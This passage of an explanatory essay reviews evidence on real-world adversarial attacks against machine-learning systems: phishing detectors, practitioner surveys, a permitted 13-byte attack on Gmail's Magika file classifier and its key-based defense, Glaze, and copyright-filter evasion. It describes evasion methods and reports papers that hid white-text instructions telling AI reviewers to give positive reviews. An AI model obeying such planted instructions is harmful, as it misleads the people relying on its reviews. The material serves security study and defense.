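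The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, the analysts would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also concede that they can't tell a gradient-based change from a lucky guess without asking the attacker. Their study is good evidence that crude methods work and are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

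Later papers have mostly repeated this finding rather than tested it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real attackers who use gradients. They add a reason to expect this in network intrusion detection, where outsiders can rarely see or query the model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already described unsophisticated attacks as more likely and "just as hard to defend against".

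### What practitioners report

Surveys can pick up attacks that never reach a public database. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, and 17.3% said someone had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of them described an attack on the machine learning itself, and three of those were cases of evasion. In one, job applicants flooded a hiring system to learn what it rewarded. The other two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted they were deliberate. Another participant had seen users test different comments to learn what set off a spam filter, then share the results.

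In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), much the same team, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, surveyed 271 practitioners about how much access an attacker would have. Only 4.1% worked on systems where outsiders could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The figure was 34.6% for attackers who can submit inputs but can't see inside the model.

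The number of queries was another mismatch. Most of the black-box attacks in an earlier overview needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants allowed outsiders a number in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many allowed an unlimited number.

These answers describe access rather than attacks, and they may understate what attackers can learn. Almost half of participants (48.1%) said they fine-tune third-party models. An attacker who can obtain the same starting model can practice on it as a good substitute for the fine-tuned one.

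### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Gmail had an even more direct version of this problem. Running every malware scanner on every attachment is too slow and expensive, so Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to the right specialized scanner. Google had published Magika, and Gmail was running it with the same parameters as the public version, so anyone could plan a white-box attack on their own computer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) did so with Gmail's permission.

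Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, a third each from the beginning, the middle and the end. The attack uses gradients to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, tries new values for them, and keeps the best replacement before moving on to the next. It changes only bytes that other programs ignore, such as comments in a PDF, so the file still opens. With 13 bytes changed, Magika misidentified the file's type 90% of the time.

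A limit on how many bytes an attacker can change is an L0 limit, but nobody is looking at the bytes. Nasr and colleagues explain why the usual reasons for keeping a change small don't apply. A file is malware if it does harm, whatever people think of it, and 100 altered bytes in a webpage's hidden comments are no more visible than ten. They count bytes to show how difficult an attack is and to compare defenses.

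The 90% figure measures how often Magika gave the wrong answer, not how often malware got through Gmail. Nasr and colleagues tested the complete attack by sending one malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. They first had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. Unlike the 13 bytes, the missing ending is visible to the recipient, who might hesitate to open the file.

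Adversarial training failed in a familiar way when Nasr and colleagues trained versions of Magika against changes of up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes. Each version became easy to fool once the attacker changed more bytes than it had been trained against. Training against changes of up to 15 bytes also lowered accuracy on normal files from 99% to below 90%.

Nasr and colleagues had more success with a defense that relies on a secret key. It scrambles the input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before a private version of the network processes it. An attacker who doesn't know the key has to train substitutes with other keys and hope that the attack carries over. With 512 substitutes and 50 changed bytes, the attack worked 20% of the time. Gmail now uses this defense. A criminal could change more than 50 bytes, however, and someone who stole the key could attack the network directly.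 The result shows that the attack now takes more work, which was their goal.

They present Magika as a case where it would make sense for a real attacker to use gradients. This fairly challenges the view that gradient-based attacks are only of academic interest, although researchers carried out this attack too.

### Who was looking

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. Many either involved no malicious attacker or had an easier route to the same goal. The review excluded cases that relied on human effort alone, so it is weak evidence of how common crude attacks are.

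In one of the more serious cases, researchers found pieces of text that the antivirus product Cylance associated with trusted programs and added them to malware, which Cylance then classified as harmless. The added text could be any length. In another case, a printed sticker on a hat was designed to defeat face recognition. The sticker may fail, however, because people notice it. Raff and colleagues point out that a strange sticker shows any human observer that the wearer has something to hide.

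In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security filter at five companies over ten months, but that recipients had recognized and reported. Some attackers used cloaking, which shows a harmless page to automatic scanners and the real one to the victim. Because the scanner and the victim see different pages, no measure of the distance between two versions of a picture describes the attack.

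In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers posted online contained concealed instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. This attack did depend on hiding, because human reviewers might read the same file, so the papers used white text or extremely small type. White text on a white page changes no pixel, so its distance from the clean page is zero under every norm and every perceptual metric, but software that extracts the text can still read it.

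| Case | What changed | Who was looking |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated boxing match | Cropping, refilming | Viewers who want the stream to work |
| Phishing pages (Apruzzese and colleagues) | Logos, names, layout | Victims, with no original beside it |
| Phishing emails (Boulila and colleagues) | Messages and cloaked pages | Recipients, who reported them |
| Cylance test | Text added to malware | Nobody |
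| Gmail test | A few bytes and the file's name | A recipient, who sees only the name |
| Instructions in research papers | White or tiny text | Reviewers, who must not see it |

People were looking in most of these cases, but none of them had an original to compare against. They would have had to miss or tolerate something different in each case.

### When a change has to stay small or pleasant

Some people who alter inputs care a great deal about the quality of the result. Someone who uploads a copyrighted song wants it to get past the platform's matching software and still sound good. Gradient-based attacks can work for this. In 2019, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein altered songs to defeat their own neural version of a song-matching method, and the altered songs also evaded YouTube's Content ID.

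However, the attacker doesn't need the change to be inaudible. Raising a song's pitch slightly moves all its components to new frequencies, so the difference between the two versions can be as strong as the song itself. The change is therefore enormous when measured by L2 or against the masking threshold, but many listeners would find nothing wrong with the result. The masking threshold suits an uploader who insists on a copy that sounds identical to the original, but for everyone else a better measure is whether people who hear only the altered version would keep listening.

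Artists have the opposite aim, since they alter their own pictures to protect them. Glaze, a tool that Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced in 2023, tries to stop image generators from learning an artist's style. It first makes a copy of the artwork x in a different style T, written Ω(x, T). It then looks for a change δ that makes the original resemble this copy to a generator's feature extractor, Φ:

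$$\min_\delta\; \|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

The second term penalizes any change whose LPIPS distance exceeds p, typically set to 0.05. A perceptual metric makes more sense here than a norm because artists won't publish work that looks damaged, but LPIPS only approximates what artists care about. Glaze's changes are easiest to see on flat colors and smooth backgrounds, and averaging over the whole picture can hide how visible they are there. Asking artists whether they would publish the result under their own name is a more direct test.

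Besides keeping the change hard to see, an artist has to move first, and Gilmer and colleagues note that whoever moves second has a significant advantage. Once a protected picture is online, anyone who wants to copy the style can download it and experiment for as long as they like. In 2024 Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr found that simple methods, such as adding noise and then enlarging the picture with standard software, were enough to get around Glaze and similar tools. The change has to be small to keep the picture attractive, which also makes it weak enough to remove. A stronger change might survive, but it would spoil the artwork.

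For commands hidden in music, the target is a voice assistant and the bystander is anyone in the room. Gilmer and colleagues point out that secrecy matters only if somebody is listening and the assistant carries out the command without announcing it. The attacker can simply speak if nobody is home, but otherwise the music needs to sound like music and the command must not sound like speech. Xu and colleagues' test, in which no volunteer understood the command once music covered it, measures this better than a masking threshold does. It doesn't show whether a listener would become suspicious, and Gilmer and colleagues wonder whether a nearly perfect recording would arouse less suspicion than a short burst of meaningless noise.

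### Attacks that no record would contain

Apruzzese and colleagues' sample consists of phishing pages that an automated system could not classify with confidence, and Boulila and colleagues' sample consists of emails that a person found suspicious. An attack that fooled both the system and the person would appear in neither sample, so these records are bound to make hidden attacks look rarer than they are. The surveys have a similar problem. In the 2022 survey, almost a third of the descriptions of circumvented systems were too vague to show what had happened.

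How strongly a lack of reports suggests a lack of attacks depends on the field. If a hidden input led to a stolen payment or an infected computer, someone would probably investigate the damage, even if nobody had noticed the input. But a song that slips past a copyright filter just stays online, with no obvious damage to prompt an investigation.

Raff and colleagues recommend taking a random sample of the inputs a model has handled and having people carefully work out the right answers, so that the check doesn't depend on anyone suspecting an attack. If a sample of n inputs contains no successful attack, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If attacks were 100 times as harmful as other mistakes, MeanSparse would start to be worth using at an attack rate of 0.08%, and a company would need to check about 3,700 inputs to rule out that rate. The audit could find attacks that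 had fooled both the model and its users, though it couldn't show whether the attacker had computed a gradient.
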